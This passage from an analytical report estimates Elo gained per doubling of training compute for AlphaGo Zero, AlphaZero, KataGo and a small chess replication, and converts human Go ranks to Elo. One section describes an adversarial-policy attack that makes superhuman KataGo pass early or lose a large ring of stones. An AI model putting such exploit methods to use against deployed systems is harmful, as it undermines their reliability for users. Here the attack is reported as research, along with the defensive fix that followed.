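In Oware and Checkers, Elo rose with network size up to a medium size, then fell for larger networks. Another set of Oware networks, trained with different settings, achieved higher ratings, so the programs had not reached perfect play.

Neumann and Gros attribute the decline to how these games end. Players remove pieces until only a few are left, and these can be arranged in relatively few ways. Checkers, for example, has only 992 positions with two kings. Many games therefore finish in the same positions, which become as common in the training data as openings. In Oware, endgames make up more than 80 per cent of positions beyond about rank 160.

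The larger Oware networks predicted endgames better than the smaller ones but openings worse. This lowers Elo, because search can solve a simple endgame even with a poor network, while openings require an accurate one. The largest network's errors on openings shrank early in training and then grew again. Neumann and Gros suggest that endgame results stay fixed as the programs improve while opening values keep changing, and that a large network that has already fitted many endgames may fail to relearn the openings.

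This mechanism is still a hypothesis, and the evidence is less clear for Checkers than for Oware. In their earlier appendix on Oware, the researchers attributed the failure to the game's input format, which gives the network seed counts instead of the yes-or-no values used for the other games. They had seen the same failure in a toy game with similar inputs. The failure disappeared when they tested each new network against the current one before using it to generate games, as in AlphaGo Zero.

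Go has neither feature, so neither explanation gives a reason to expect larger Go networks to become weaker. The network's inputs are yes-or-no values, and a game usually ends with many stones on the board in one of a vast number of arrangements.

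## Where human Go players fall on the Elo scale

Go players have long shared a scale of ranks, so their ranks can show roughly which humans a program of a given Elo would match. This requires finding how many Elo points separate neighbouring ranks, then tying at least one rank to a player with a known Elo. Both steps add error, mostly for beginner ranks.

### Ranks and handicap stones

People who have just learned the rules start at about 30 kyu, and the number falls as they improve. The next rank after 1 kyu is 1 dan, and dan numbers rise with strength, usually to 7 dan for amateurs. Neubauer (2024), in *Strength Estimation in the Game of Go*, describes a 20 kyu player as a beginner and a 1 kyu player as a decent amateur, and notes that ranks are inconsistent between communities. Professional leagues have separate ranks, from 1 dan to 9 dan.

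Amateur ranks measure strength in handicap stones. In an even game, Black moves first and White receives about 6.5 points in compensation. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black, White gets no compensation, and Black may start with several stones on the board. The European Go Database counts a handicap of H stones as H − 0.5 ranks. Three stones therefore offset only 2.5 of the three ranks between a 4 dan and a 1 dan, so the 4 dan should still be a slight favourite.

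Handicaps seem to add up fairly well even over large differences in rank. One player in the forum thread *How strong is Alphago (blitz mode) ?* once gave an opponent 41 stones based on their ranks and won by only 10 points. KGS's *Rating System Math*, a guide to ratings on an online Go server, is more cautious about handicaps of more than a few stones.

Professional ranks are much closer together. On the European scale, a 1 dan professional is level with an amateur 7 dan, and each further professional dan adds 0.3 of an amateur rank, so a 9 dan professional is 2.4 amateur ranks above a 1 dan professional. These are only typical values. Professional organisations award the ranks as titles, and KGS does not calculate them from results. A graph in the forum thread *Mamumamu0413's best rating site ever?* shows an extremely wide spread of ratings among Japanese professionals of the same dan.

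### How much Elo one rank is worth

European ratings look like Elo ratings but work differently. Each rank covers exactly 100 points, so 20 kyu is 100, 1 dan is 2,100 and 7 dan is 2,700. The win probability for a 100-point gap therefore has to change with strength. Until 2021, leaving aside a small correction, the expected score of a player D points behind was

E = 1 / (1 + e^(D/a))

where a fell from 200 at 20 kyu to 70 at 7 dan. Setting this equal to the Elo formula gives an Elo gap of 174 × D/a. One rank was thus worth 87 Elo at 20 kyu and 248 at 7 dan.

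A commission of the European Go Federation later compared these expected scores with 20 years of tournament results and recommended a new formula, according to one of its members, gennan (2020), in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*. The revised system took effect in April 2021, as gennan reported in the same thread. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, print the version in use when they wrote. For players with European ratings A and B, the first player's chance of winning is

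P = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − A) / (3300 − B))^7)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a strength of (3300 − G)^(−7) for a player rated G. Taking logarithms gives

Elo = constant − 2,800 × log10(3300 − G)

KGS uses a similar formula, in which a constant k sets how strongly a difference in rank affects the result. Labelle (2021), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, converts its values to 148 Elo per rank from 30 kyu to 5 kyu and 226 from 2 dan upwards. The three systems compare as follows, with the European figures calculated from the formulas for a player facing an opponent one rank stronger:

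| Weaker player | European formula before 2021 | European formula since 2021 | KGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 87 Elo | 39 Elo | 148 Elo |
| 10 kyu | 116 | 57 | 148 |
| 1 dan | 174 | 106 | between 148 and 226 |
| 4 dan | 204 | 143 | 226 |
| 6 dan | 232 | 187 | 226 |

DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, contains two different conversions from KGS dan ranks to Elo. Labelle found that the caption of its rating chart equates one rank with 230 Elo, or a 79 per cent chance of winning, but the ranks on the chart's axis are spaced about 160 Elo apart. The caption's figure is close to KGS's own value for 2 dan and above, and may come from it.

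Handicap games provide a separate check on these two figures. Google Research reports in *AlphaGo*, a post about the 2016 paper, that AlphaGo beat the other leading programs even after giving them four free moves. Labelle used the paper's handicap results to calculate about 153 Elo per stone between 2 and 6 dan on KGS and 187 between 6 and 10 dan. The axis therefore fits ordinary dan players better than the caption does.

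The newer European formula is the best supported because the commission fitted it to real results, but it may still give too few Elo points per rank. Labelle points out that players' ratings always contain some error, so some apparent upsets are really games between players of nearly equal strength. This makes the skill gap between ranks look smaller than it is. The European statistics are also unreliable below about 12 kyu, because for years the lowest rank was 20 kyu and many weaker players shared it.

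### Why a stone decides more games between strong players

A handicap stone is worth roughly the same number of points on the board at every level, and Labelle assumes about 14. Beginners often lose large groups by accident, so the score can swing by far more than that. Strong players make smaller mistakes, and a 14-point lead is usually enough for them to win.

A simple model shows how large this effect is. Suppose the final margin between two equally strong players follows a bell curve centred on zero, and a one-rank advantage shifts the centre by 14 points. To match the newer European formula, the standard deviation of the margin would have to be about 80 points at 14 kyu and 27 at 4 dan. For professionals, Labelle estimates 302 Elo per stone from statistics on how one point of compensation changes the result. That implies a standard deviation of about 13 points.

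In the thread on AlphaGo's strength, a European 4 dan called Uberdude estimated how often a player would beat an equal opponent after receiving two handicap stones. The estimates were perhaps 60 per cent for 14 kyus, 75 per cent for European 4 dans and at least 95 per cent for top professionals. Two stones count as one and a half ranks, so these percentages correspond to 47, 127 and at least 341 Elo per rank. The newer formula gives similar values, 48 at 14 kyu and 143 at 4 dan.

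Between perfect players, a one-stone handicap would decide every game, so a stone would be worth infinitely many Elo points. The European rating formula reaches this limit at 3,300, or 13 dan on the amateur scale. Labelle puts perfect play at about the same rank, based on the common estimate that it is three ranks above the best professionals. The Elo gap between two superhuman programs can therefore be very large even if a handicap of one or two stones would make their games even.

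### Landmarks from random play to AlphaGo Zero

The formulas give only the distance between ranks. To place the ranks on a scale with known human players, Wang and colleagues used Ilya Shikshin, the top-rated European professional in 2022. Shikshin had a European rating of 2,830 and an Elo of 2,979 on goratings.org, a site by the programmer Rémi Coulom that rates professionals worldwide. Fixing the formula at this one player gives

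Elo = 10,461 − 2,800 × log10(3300 − G)

The table below applies this conversion to the four ranks. The third column uses the older European formula instead, adding up one rank at a time.

| Landmark | Elo | With the older formula | Scale and origin of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −4,000 to −3,000 | – | AlphaGo Zero scale; read off the start of its learning curve |
| Beginner (20 kyu) | 650 | −910 | goratings.org; calculated |
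| Amateur 1 dan | 1,840 | 1,450 | goratings.org; calculated |
| Strong amateur (6 dan) | 2,490 | 2,420 | goratings.org; calculated |
| New professional | 2,680 | 2,660 | goratings.org; calculated |
| World's best player in 2022 | 3,845 | – | goratings.org; printed in Wang and colleagues |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | – | AlphaGo Zero scale; printed in Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | about 4,500 | – | AlphaGo Zero scale; read off a graph |
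| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 | – | AlphaGo Zero scale; printed in Silver and colleagues |

The conversion is fairly stable at the professional end, though it depends on a single player, Shikshin. If his European rating were 30 points too low, which is less than a third of a rank, the Elo figures for all four ranks would fall by about 80. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* page describes evidence that a 2 dan player in 2000 would have been only 1 dan in 2020 at the same strength, and that European grades differ from those in America and East Asia. So an amateur 1 dan could easily be 100 or 200 points away from the figure in the table.

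The beginner's rating is much less certain. The two European formulas differ by more than 1,500 points at 20 kyu, and KGS's values would put the beginner even lower. The rating for random play has even less connection to human results. Under the newer formula, even a rating of −3,000 would be about 600 ranks below 20 kyu, which makes no sense as a handicap. The formula probably fails that far below the players it was fitted to, and self-play inflation may also have stretched the lower end of AlphaGo Zero's curve.

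AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, is rated slightly below the best human of 2022 in the table. This comparison is unreliable because the two ratings come from different scales, and the matches that tie DeepMind's scale to human players were short. Taken literally, a four-to-one score implies a lead of 241 points, which would put Lee Sedol at about 3,500 on DeepMind's scale.

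Wang and colleagues give a good example of how much the choice of anchor matters. They wanted to know the strength of a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move and had never played a human. They started from older programs with known amateur ranks and added the measured Elo gap to AlphaZero:

| Anchor | Rank assumed for the anchor | Elo gap to AlphaZero | AlphaZero on goratings.org |
|---|---|---|---|
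| Pachi, 10,000 search steps | 2 dan | 1,868 | 3,813 |
| Pachi, 100,000 search steps | at most 4 dan | 1,230 | 3,419 |
| GNU Go | 10 to 11 kyu | 2,099 | 3,174 |

Depending on the conversion, the same program ranks either nearly level with the world's best player or roughly 300th in the world. A fourth conversion, based on AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, put the program slightly above Lee. A conversion that starts from weak amateurs and spans 2,000 Elo points can therefore be wrong by several hundred points.

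### The whole human range and the trained range

The gap between a 20 kyu player and the world's best player is about 3,200 Elo under the newer European formula and about 4,800 under the older one. Starting at 30 kyu, the level of someone who has just learned the rules, would add about 330 points to the 3,200 if the newer formula still holds there.

The range among people who have trained seriously is much narrower. The gap between an amateur 1 dan and the world's best is 2,000 points with the newer formula and 2,400 with the older. The gap between a new professional and the world's best is about 1,200 points with either. The formulas agree better on the second gap because it starts closer to Shikshin, whose rating fixes the scale.

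Ranks can be a misleading measure of these distances. With the newer formula, the 20 ranks from 20 kyu to 1 dan cover about 1,200 Elo points. A new professional and the world champion are just as many points apart, but fewer than four ranks apart on the same scale. A program gaining Elo at a steady rate would pass quickly through the kyu ranks and then seem to slow down among professionals. How quickly a program crossed the human range therefore depends on whether the range starts with beginners or with trained players.

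### KataGo's strength in human terms

In rating comparisons, a program is superhuman if its rating is higher than the best human's. In 2022 the best human was rated 3,845 on goratings.org. The same network can be rated above or below that level depending on how much it searches.

Wang and colleagues estimated the human-equivalent strength of the best KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. They started with ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals in the world's top 30. Assuming it would score at least 90 per cent against the best human, they rated it 400 points above that player, at 4,245. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, which put it at 4,395.

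An older KataGo network was about as strong as this later version when both used 1,600 visits per move. The researchers assumed that they would also be equal at the 80,000 visits ELF OpenGo had used against the professionals. The newer KataGo network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the older one with 1,600 visits, which puts it 823 points behind. Extending the older network's gain from search out to 80,000 visits added another 834 points to the gap. The raw network therefore came out at 4,395 − 1,657, or about 2,738. The researchers then added the measured gains from search:

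| Search used by the KataGo network | Estimated Elo on goratings.org | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 visits | 3,063 | Among the world's top 500 |
| 512 visits | 4,500 | More than 600 points above the best human |

They judged the network to be superhuman with more than 128 visits. The first step is the weakest, because 20 wins out of 20 are statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83 per cent, or a lead of 277 points, and because two of the four professionals ranked only 23rd and 30th. Using 277 points instead of 400 would lower all three estimates by about 120, but the version with 512 visits would still be far above the threshold.

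Results against humans on KGS roughly support the estimate for the raw network. Three bots running a slightly weaker KataGo network without search ranked between 31st and 35th on the server, among people including several of Europe's top 100. But people may play less carefully on KGS than in tournaments, and they can practise against a bot that never changes.

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's raw network at 3,055, which is 317 points above the KataGo estimate. Wang and colleagues expected the newer KataGo network to be at least as strong as AlphaGo Zero's. If they are right, DeepMind's ratings may be too high by 300 points or more relative to these goratings.org estimates, or the KataGo estimates may be too low.

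### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues showed that a program with a superhuman rating can still be easy for some opponents to beat. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against fixed versions of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak checkpoints, then against stronger ones, and finally against versions with more search.

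The first adversary got the raw network to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers prevented this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and repeated the training. The next adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

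This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, after training with about 14 per cent of the compute used for KataGo, yet it lost to human amateurs. No single Elo rating can describe both results. Its win rate against KataGo would place it 623 points above a program already far stronger than the best human, while its losses to people would place it below an ordinary amateur.

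People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that a human professional would almost certainly convert into a win.

These losses don't change the rating threshold of 3,845, which a human earned in ordinary games, or the training compute KataGo needed to play ordinary Go better than the best human. KataGo's rating still predicts its results against opponents who play normally. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had used the weakness before their work, although professionals had been studying with KataGo since 2019.

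A rating above the threshold does not guarantee a win against every human opponent. KataGo's fitted Elo would fall if many opponents in the rating pool used the attack, even if its ordinary play did not change.

More search reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. With ten million visits per move, which would take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games to the adversary. KataGo's developers then began 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with the ring pattern. A network trained this way and using only 32 visits per move won all 50 games against the original adversary. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

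## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's self-taught Go programs went from random moves to playing far better than the best humans within single training runs. Silver and colleagues published rating curves for two runs of AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and the AlphaZero papers added curves for Go, chess and shogi. The papers give figures for the number of games, the training times and the final match results, but they show the curves only as graphs. The most reliable points on those graphs are where a run matched a program of known strength. Converting the amount of training at those points to compute gives the Elo gained per doubling.

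### Two runs, 3.6 doublings apart

The first AlphaGo Zero run lasted three days. For the second, DeepMind started again from random play with a network twice as deep and trained it for 40 days. Both runs used 1,600 visits per move in self-play, so the only other inputs to the formula for training compute are the number of games, the length of a game and the compute per evaluation.

| | 3-day run | 40-day run | Origin of the number |
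|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks | printed |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million | printed |
| Moves per game | 200 | 200 | assumed |
| Network evaluations | 1.6 × 10¹² | 9.3 × 10¹² | calculated |
| Operations per evaluation | 16 billion | 33 billion | calculated |
| Training compute | 2.5 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | calculated |
| Compute per day | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 7.7 × 10²¹ | calculated |

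The names "20 blocks" and "40 blocks" include each network's first layer, which takes far less compute than the other blocks, so the table uses 19 and 39 blocks. Counting the first layer as a full block would give 17 and 34 billion operations per evaluation, and totals of 2.7 × 10²² and 3.2 × 10²³. Either way, the second run used about 12 times as much compute as the first, or 3.6 doublings. The deeper network accounts for one of those doublings and the additional games for the other 2.6.

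Game length is the least certain number. McAllester put the first run's total thinking time at about 8 years, which at 0.4 seconds per move implies games of roughly 130 moves. Games that short would lower both totals by about a third, but the runs would still be 3.6 doublings apart. The larger run also stored the positions it had evaluated, so some visits needed no new evaluation and the run used somewhat less compute than estimated.

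The total of 3.1 × 10²³ operations for the 40-day run falls between two published estimates. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) put AlphaGo Zero at roughly 1.6 × 10²³, and the research group Epoch AI lists about 3.4 × 10²³. These estimates differ by about one doubling, so the total is probably uncertain by about that much.

Within a run, the network and the number of visits per move stayed the same, so every hour used about the same amount of compute as long as the hardware didn't change. Compute per day in the 40-day run was within 10 per cent of that in the 3-day run, which suggests that DeepMind used a similar number of chips for both. Training time is a poor measure of compute when the hardware differs. At 0.4 seconds per move, the 3-day run must have had about 1,500 searches running at once to finish its games in three days. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 chips, so an hour of its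 training used several times as much compute.

### How DeepMind anchored the ratings

After the 40-day run, DeepMind held a tournament with 5 seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero was rated highest, at 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which used the same type of network but began by learning from human games, was rated 4,858. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144.

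To anchor the Elo scale, DeepMind fixed AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at their ratings from its 2016 paper. It also included the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues write that without the human matches, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". This self-play inflation occurs because a new version learns to exploit the particular mistakes of related versions, so it gains more points against them than it would against unrelated opponents.

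Human matches correct the level of the scale better than its spread. AlphaGo's four-to-one win over Lee Sedol is statistically compatible with any true win rate from about 28 to 99 per cent. An error in that anchor would raise or lower all the nearby ratings together without changing a slope. Inflated gaps between successive versions do make a slope too steep, and none of the human matches used as anchors involved a program stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

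AlphaGo Master played top professionals online in January 2017 and won all 60 games. That record rules out a true win rate below about 95 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 515 Elo points. Ke Jie, the best player at the time, had a rating of roughly 3,700, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). Even if all the opponents had been as strong as Ke Jie, the record would be compatible with a rating of about 4,200 for Master, more than 600 points below the one DeepMind calculated. The human results therefore show that Master was superhuman but do not establish by how much.

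These ratings are on the ordinary Elo scale, which uses base 10, although the formula printed in the paper and repeated in the AlphaZero preprint uses base e. A later match confirms this. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, with two hours per player. The 327-point gap between them in the earlier tournament predicts 87 wins with base 10 and 69 with base e.

The learning curves come from separate games, in which the checkpoints had 0.4 seconds per move. DeepMind rated the checkpoints against one another and against older programs with fixed ratings. Tournament and curve ratings are not directly comparable, because the tournament allowed more than 12 times as much thinking time. The graph of the 40-day run in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) has reference lines at about 3,500 for AlphaGo Lee and 4,750 for Master, which are about 240 and 110 points below their respective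 tournament ratings.

### The 3-day curve

The 3-day run passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, exactly halfway through. The following points on its curve can be tied to an hour and a rating:

| Training time | Compute | What the run had reached | Elo | Origin of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | none | random play | −4,000 to −3,000 | read off the graph |
| 3 hours | 1.1 × 10²¹ | play resembling a beginner's | 650 or −910 | converted from 20 kyu |
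| 36 hours | 1.3 × 10²² | level with AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | printed (tournament) |
| 72 hours | 2.5 × 10²² | end of the run | about 4,500 | read off the graph |

The starting point can't be used to calculate a slope, because doubling zero compute never gives a positive amount. Compute doubled 3.6 times between 3 and 36 hours. If the program had the rating of a 20 kyu player at 3 hours, it gained about 860 Elo per doubling over that period with the newer European formula and 1,300 with the older one. Compute doubled once more between 36 and 72 hours, and the program gained about 760 points. If AlphaGo Lee belongs at 3,500 on this curve as well, the gain from that last doubling was 1,000.

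The point at 3 hours, after about 200,000 games, is by far the weakest. Silver and colleagues compare the program with a beginner because it was greedily capturing stones, but they did not test it against beginners. AlphaGo Zero also learned skills in an order that no human follows. People learn ladders, which are chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, in their first lessons, but the program learned them only much later in training. A program that looks like a beginner in one respect may therefore be much stronger or weaker than a 20 kyu player overall.

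A straight line between 3 and 36 hours suggests that the program reached amateur 1 dan after roughly 8 to 11 hours and the level of a new professional after roughly 15 to 20, depending on the European formula. It would have passed the best human of 2022 after about 40 hours. These times are consistent with how it played. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones could survive, and within 24 hours it was beating an identical network that DeepMind had trained on human games.

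Accuracy at predicting professionals' moves can rank networks in the wrong order of playing strength. The network trained on human games predicted 54 per cent of these moves, compared with 49 per cent for AlphaGo Zero, but still lost to it. AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting the winners of professional games.

Even the lowest of these slopes, 760 Elo per doubling, is five times the 154 that Jones found for Hex. The learning rate explains part of the difference in the second half of the run. DeepMind cut the rate tenfold after 400,000 training steps and again after 600,000. If training ran at an even pace, those cuts came at about 41 and 62 hours, between the last two points in the table. Some of the 760 points were therefore delayed gains from earlier compute.

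Network size matters more in the first half. AlphaGo Zero used 20 blocks from the first game, when a much smaller network could have learned the basics from many more games for the same compute. Part of its Elo gain therefore came from closing the gap to the compute frontier, the best rating achievable with a given amount of compute, whereas Jones's Hex slope describes the frontier itself. Self-play may also have inflated the rating differences, especially at the low end, where the only anchors were a few old programs of amateur strength.

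### The 40-day curve

The graph of the longer run shows days on a linear axis, where a constant gain per doubling always looks like a slowdown. A program gaining 300 points per doubling would take one day to gain them after day 1 and twenty days after day 20. A forum member reading the graph thought that returns began to diminish just as AlphaGo Zero reached AlphaGo Lee's strength. pwaldron, in *AlphaGo Zero*, added that progress was quite slow after about day 15, but compute grew by only 1.4 doublings between day 15 and day 40.

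The last part of this curve gives a usable slope. AlphaGo Zero reached Master's level after 21 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data*, and the remaining 19 days were 0.93 doublings. It ended 327 Elo points ahead of Master in the tournament, and its 89 wins in the long match correspond to a lead of 363 points. These leads imply a slope of 350 to 390 Elo per doubling. The learning rate cuts did not affect this stretch, because at the run's average pace the last one came before day 8.

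However, the date when AlphaGo Zero drew level with Master is uncertain, because its curve was rising slowly and unevenly by then. The slope falls to about 265 Elo per doubling if the date was day 17 and is about 480 if it was day 25. The lead was also measured in games with more thinking time than those used for the curve, and the two programs may not have benefited equally from the extra time.

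Comparing the ends of the two runs avoids most of these problems. Each end point is a finished network whose learning rate had already dropped, and both curves used 0.4 seconds per move. The 3-day run ended at about 4,500 Elo. The 40-day run ended at over 5,000, according to McAllester, and its tournament rating was 5,185. The gain is therefore between 500 and 685 points over 3.6 doublings, or 140 to 190 Elo per doubling. The upper figure compares ratings from different time limits and is probably too high. This range is the best estimate AlphaGo Zero offers for superhuman play, but it rests on only two networks, which may have been too small for their compute. The range is close to the slope for Hex.

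DeepMind compared network designs by training four networks on the same two million self-play games and using each in the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with residual blocks added more than 600 Elo. Using one network for both the policy and the value, instead of two, added about 600 more. At 140 to 190 Elo per doubling, the two changes together would equal the gain from six to nine doublings of training compute. A slope measures the Elo gained per doubling for one design only, and a graph that mixes old and new designs would be much steeper.

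### AlphaZero's two training times for Go

AlphaZero's Go run has two very different published training times. In the December 2017 preprint, the run took 34 hours and passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., Science) gave these times as 13 days and 30 hours, respectively. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, compared the figures on a mailing list for Go programmers and asked whether they were a typing error. The times and numbers of games for chess and shogi were the same in both papers.

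AlphaZero made 800 visits per move, which took 200 milliseconds in Go. That is 4,000 evaluations per second, exactly a quarter of the speed the preprint gives for a machine with four chips, so each of the 5,000 chips was evidently running one search at a time. Dividing the total chip time by 200 milliseconds gives the number of moves, and dividing that by the number of games gives the average length of a game.

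| | Preprint, 2017 | Science, 2018 | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 34 hours | 13 days | printed |
| Self-play games | 21 million | 140 million | printed |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 | printed |
| Level with AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours, 165,000 steps | 30 hours, 74,000 steps | printed |
| Moves per game | 146 | 201 | calculated |
| Training compute | 4.0 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²³ | calculated |
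| Games won against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero | 60% | 61% | printed |

Both versions give a believable length for a Go game, and in both, the hours and steps at the crossing match the pace of the whole run. A typing error would be unlikely to leave so many numbers consistent. DeepMind's announcement (Silver, Hubert and colleagues 2018, *AlphaZero*) also gives 30 hours and 13 days. The two papers most likely describe separate runs, although neither explains why DeepMind would have trained the program again. The later run's 201 moves per game also support the 200 assumed for AlphaGo Zero.

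The two sets of figures come from different training runs and can't be combined. Pairing the preprint's 8 hours with the later 13 days would put AlphaGo Lee's level 5.3 doublings before the end of training, but the actual distance is about 2.1 doublings in the earlier run and 3.2 in the later one.

The later run used nine times as much compute and ended at about the same strength. One explanation is the amount of self-play. Each training step used 4,096 positions, for a total of 2.9 billion in either run. The earlier run generated about 3.1 billion positions, roughly one for each position used in training. The later run generated 28 billion, so at least nine-tenths of them went unused. Fresher data apparently helped at first, since the later run passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer than half as many steps, but the advantage was gone by the end of training.

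AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run generated about one billion positions and used each one 1.5 times on average. It also rotated and reflected each position to make eight training examples, which AlphaZero did not do because chess and shogi lack Go's symmetry. AlphaGo Zero matched AlphaGo Lee's strength after 1.3 × 10²² operations, the earlier AlphaZero run after 0.9 × 10²², and the later one after roughly 3.7 × 10²². The three runs used the same method and network, but the compute they needed to reach this strength differed by up to two doublings.

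The later AlphaZero also gained less Elo per doubling than the earlier run. Its 61 per cent win rate against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero corresponds to a lead of 78 points, which would put it at about 4,580 if AlphaGo Zero stood at 4,500. That is 840 points above AlphaGo Lee, gained in 3.2 doublings, or 260 Elo per doubling. The earlier run made almost the same gain in 2.1 doublings, or about 400 per doubling. DeepMind lowered the learning rate three times during each run, so some of this gain may again be due to earlier compute.

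Each training step took a fixed amount of compute within a run, so the steps on the horizontal axis of the AlphaZero graphs can be converted to compute by multiplication. A step took about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in the earlier Go run and 5 × 10¹⁷ in the later one. The ratings on these curves are for games with one second per move, enough for about 16,000 visits in Go, compared with 1,600 on AlphaGo Zero's curve. The compute used for play was constant along each curve but differed between the two programs.

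### Chess, shogi and the effect of draws

AlphaZero needed far less compute for chess and shogi than for Go. A chessboard has 64 squares and a shogi board 81, so an evaluation by the same network takes about 2.9 and 3.6 billion operations respectively. The hardware calculation gives 92 moves per game in chess and 113 in shogi, counting each player's moves separately. The chess run then comes to 9 × 10²¹ operations and the shogi run to 8 × 10²¹, each about a fortieth of the later Go run.

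In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after 4 hours, 300,000 training steps and 4 × 10²¹ operations. In shogi, it overtook Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, after 2 hours, 110,000 training steps and 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. Silver and colleagues report similar performance in all the independent runs.

The matches at the end of training show how much AlphaZero had gained since each crossing:

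| Game | Program overtaken | Doublings from then to the end | Final lead | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (later run) | AlphaGo Lee | 3.2 | 840 | 260 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 2.7 | 406 | 152 |
| Chess | Stockfish | 1.2 | 52 | 43 |

The lead over Elmo is based on AlphaZero winning 91.2 per cent of games, and the lead over Stockfish on 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses. The slopes for chess and shogi are probably too high, because part of each lead comes from compute used during play rather than training. AlphaZero overtook both programs at one second per move, but the final matches allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero's play improved more with additional time than Stockfish's or Elmo's did.

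The chess slope is so low mainly because of draws. Against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, so its score was only 57 per cent, a lead of 52 Elo. Counting only the 161 games with a winner, it scored 96 per cent, which would be a lead of 565 Elo.

Draws also become more common as players improve. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, so even a program that makes no mistakes can win only if its opponent makes a serious one. When two programs both rarely make serious mistakes, they draw nearly every game and the Elo gap between them shrinks towards zero, even if one makes fewer of them. A learning curve in chess can therefore flatten while each doubling of compute still halves the program's error rate.

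The match conditions matter for the same reason. In the preprint's match, with one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Its score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, about twice the lead in the longer match, and would raise the slope to 82 Elo per doubling. With so many draws, a modest change in the number of wins changes the slope a great deal. Go does not have this problem, because White's compensation includes a half point, which makes a drawn score impossible.

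### Self-play chess for 43 dollars

A single researcher can now train a strong chess program from random play in a few days. Braun did so in 2026 on a rented machine with eight consumer graphics cards. The final run lasted 2.5 days, cost $43.20 and produced 3.25 million games. That price excludes the many experiments needed to develop the method.

The run started with a network of 12 blocks of 128 channels and later switched to one with 14 blocks of 160 channels, both much smaller than AlphaZero's. An evaluation took 0.45 billion operations with the first network and 0.83 billion with the second. With Braun's estimate of 100 billion visits, the run used between 4.5 × 10¹⁹ and 8.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. AlphaZero's chess run used 110 to 200 times as much compute, or about seven more doublings.

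With 100,000 visits per move, the program reached 3,251 Elo on a scale based on Stockfish 13, a newer version than the one AlphaZero played. Braun calibrated the scale using published ratings for Stockfish at limited amounts of search, and the program was about 400 points below the top. AlphaZero was never rated on this scale, so the difference between the two programs' ratings would not give the Elo gained per doubling over the seven doublings.

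Progress was slow by the end of training. Braun rated the program with 64 visits per move 28 times over 9.2 hours, and the average of the last 14 ratings was only 3 points above that of the first 14. Some of this flatness again comes from measuring progress in hours instead of doublings. The midpoints of the two halves were 4.6 hours apart, which late in a 60-hour run is about a ninth of a doubling. The 3-point gain therefore corresponds to 26 Elo per doubling, while the Hex rate of 150 would have produced a gain of only 17 points. If each rating is based on about 100 games, the difference between the averages is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the measurements can't distinguish a real plateau from steady progress at the Hex rate.

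Other tests make a plateau more likely. Three checkpoints from late in training scored 2,710, 2,714 and 2,658 with 400 visits per move, showing no lasting improvement. Braun also tried a larger network that started with the same predictions as the current one. It recovered the old strength but did not clearly exceed it. Braun expects further training to add tens of points, not hundreds, and suggests larger gains would need a much larger network, more visits in self-play, more new games per training step or a larger store of past positions.

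Improvements to the method had a clear effect. An earlier three-day run in the same project ended with a much weaker player than the final run, which was half a day shorter. Many of the changes produced more games from the same hardware, for example by using less precise arithmetic and keeping the graphics cards busy. These changes let the hardware do more operations in the same time, but didn't make a given number of operations more useful. Others, such as starting half the games from positions with promising untried moves, may have taught the network more per game, but Braun did not measure how much Elo each added.

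## Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

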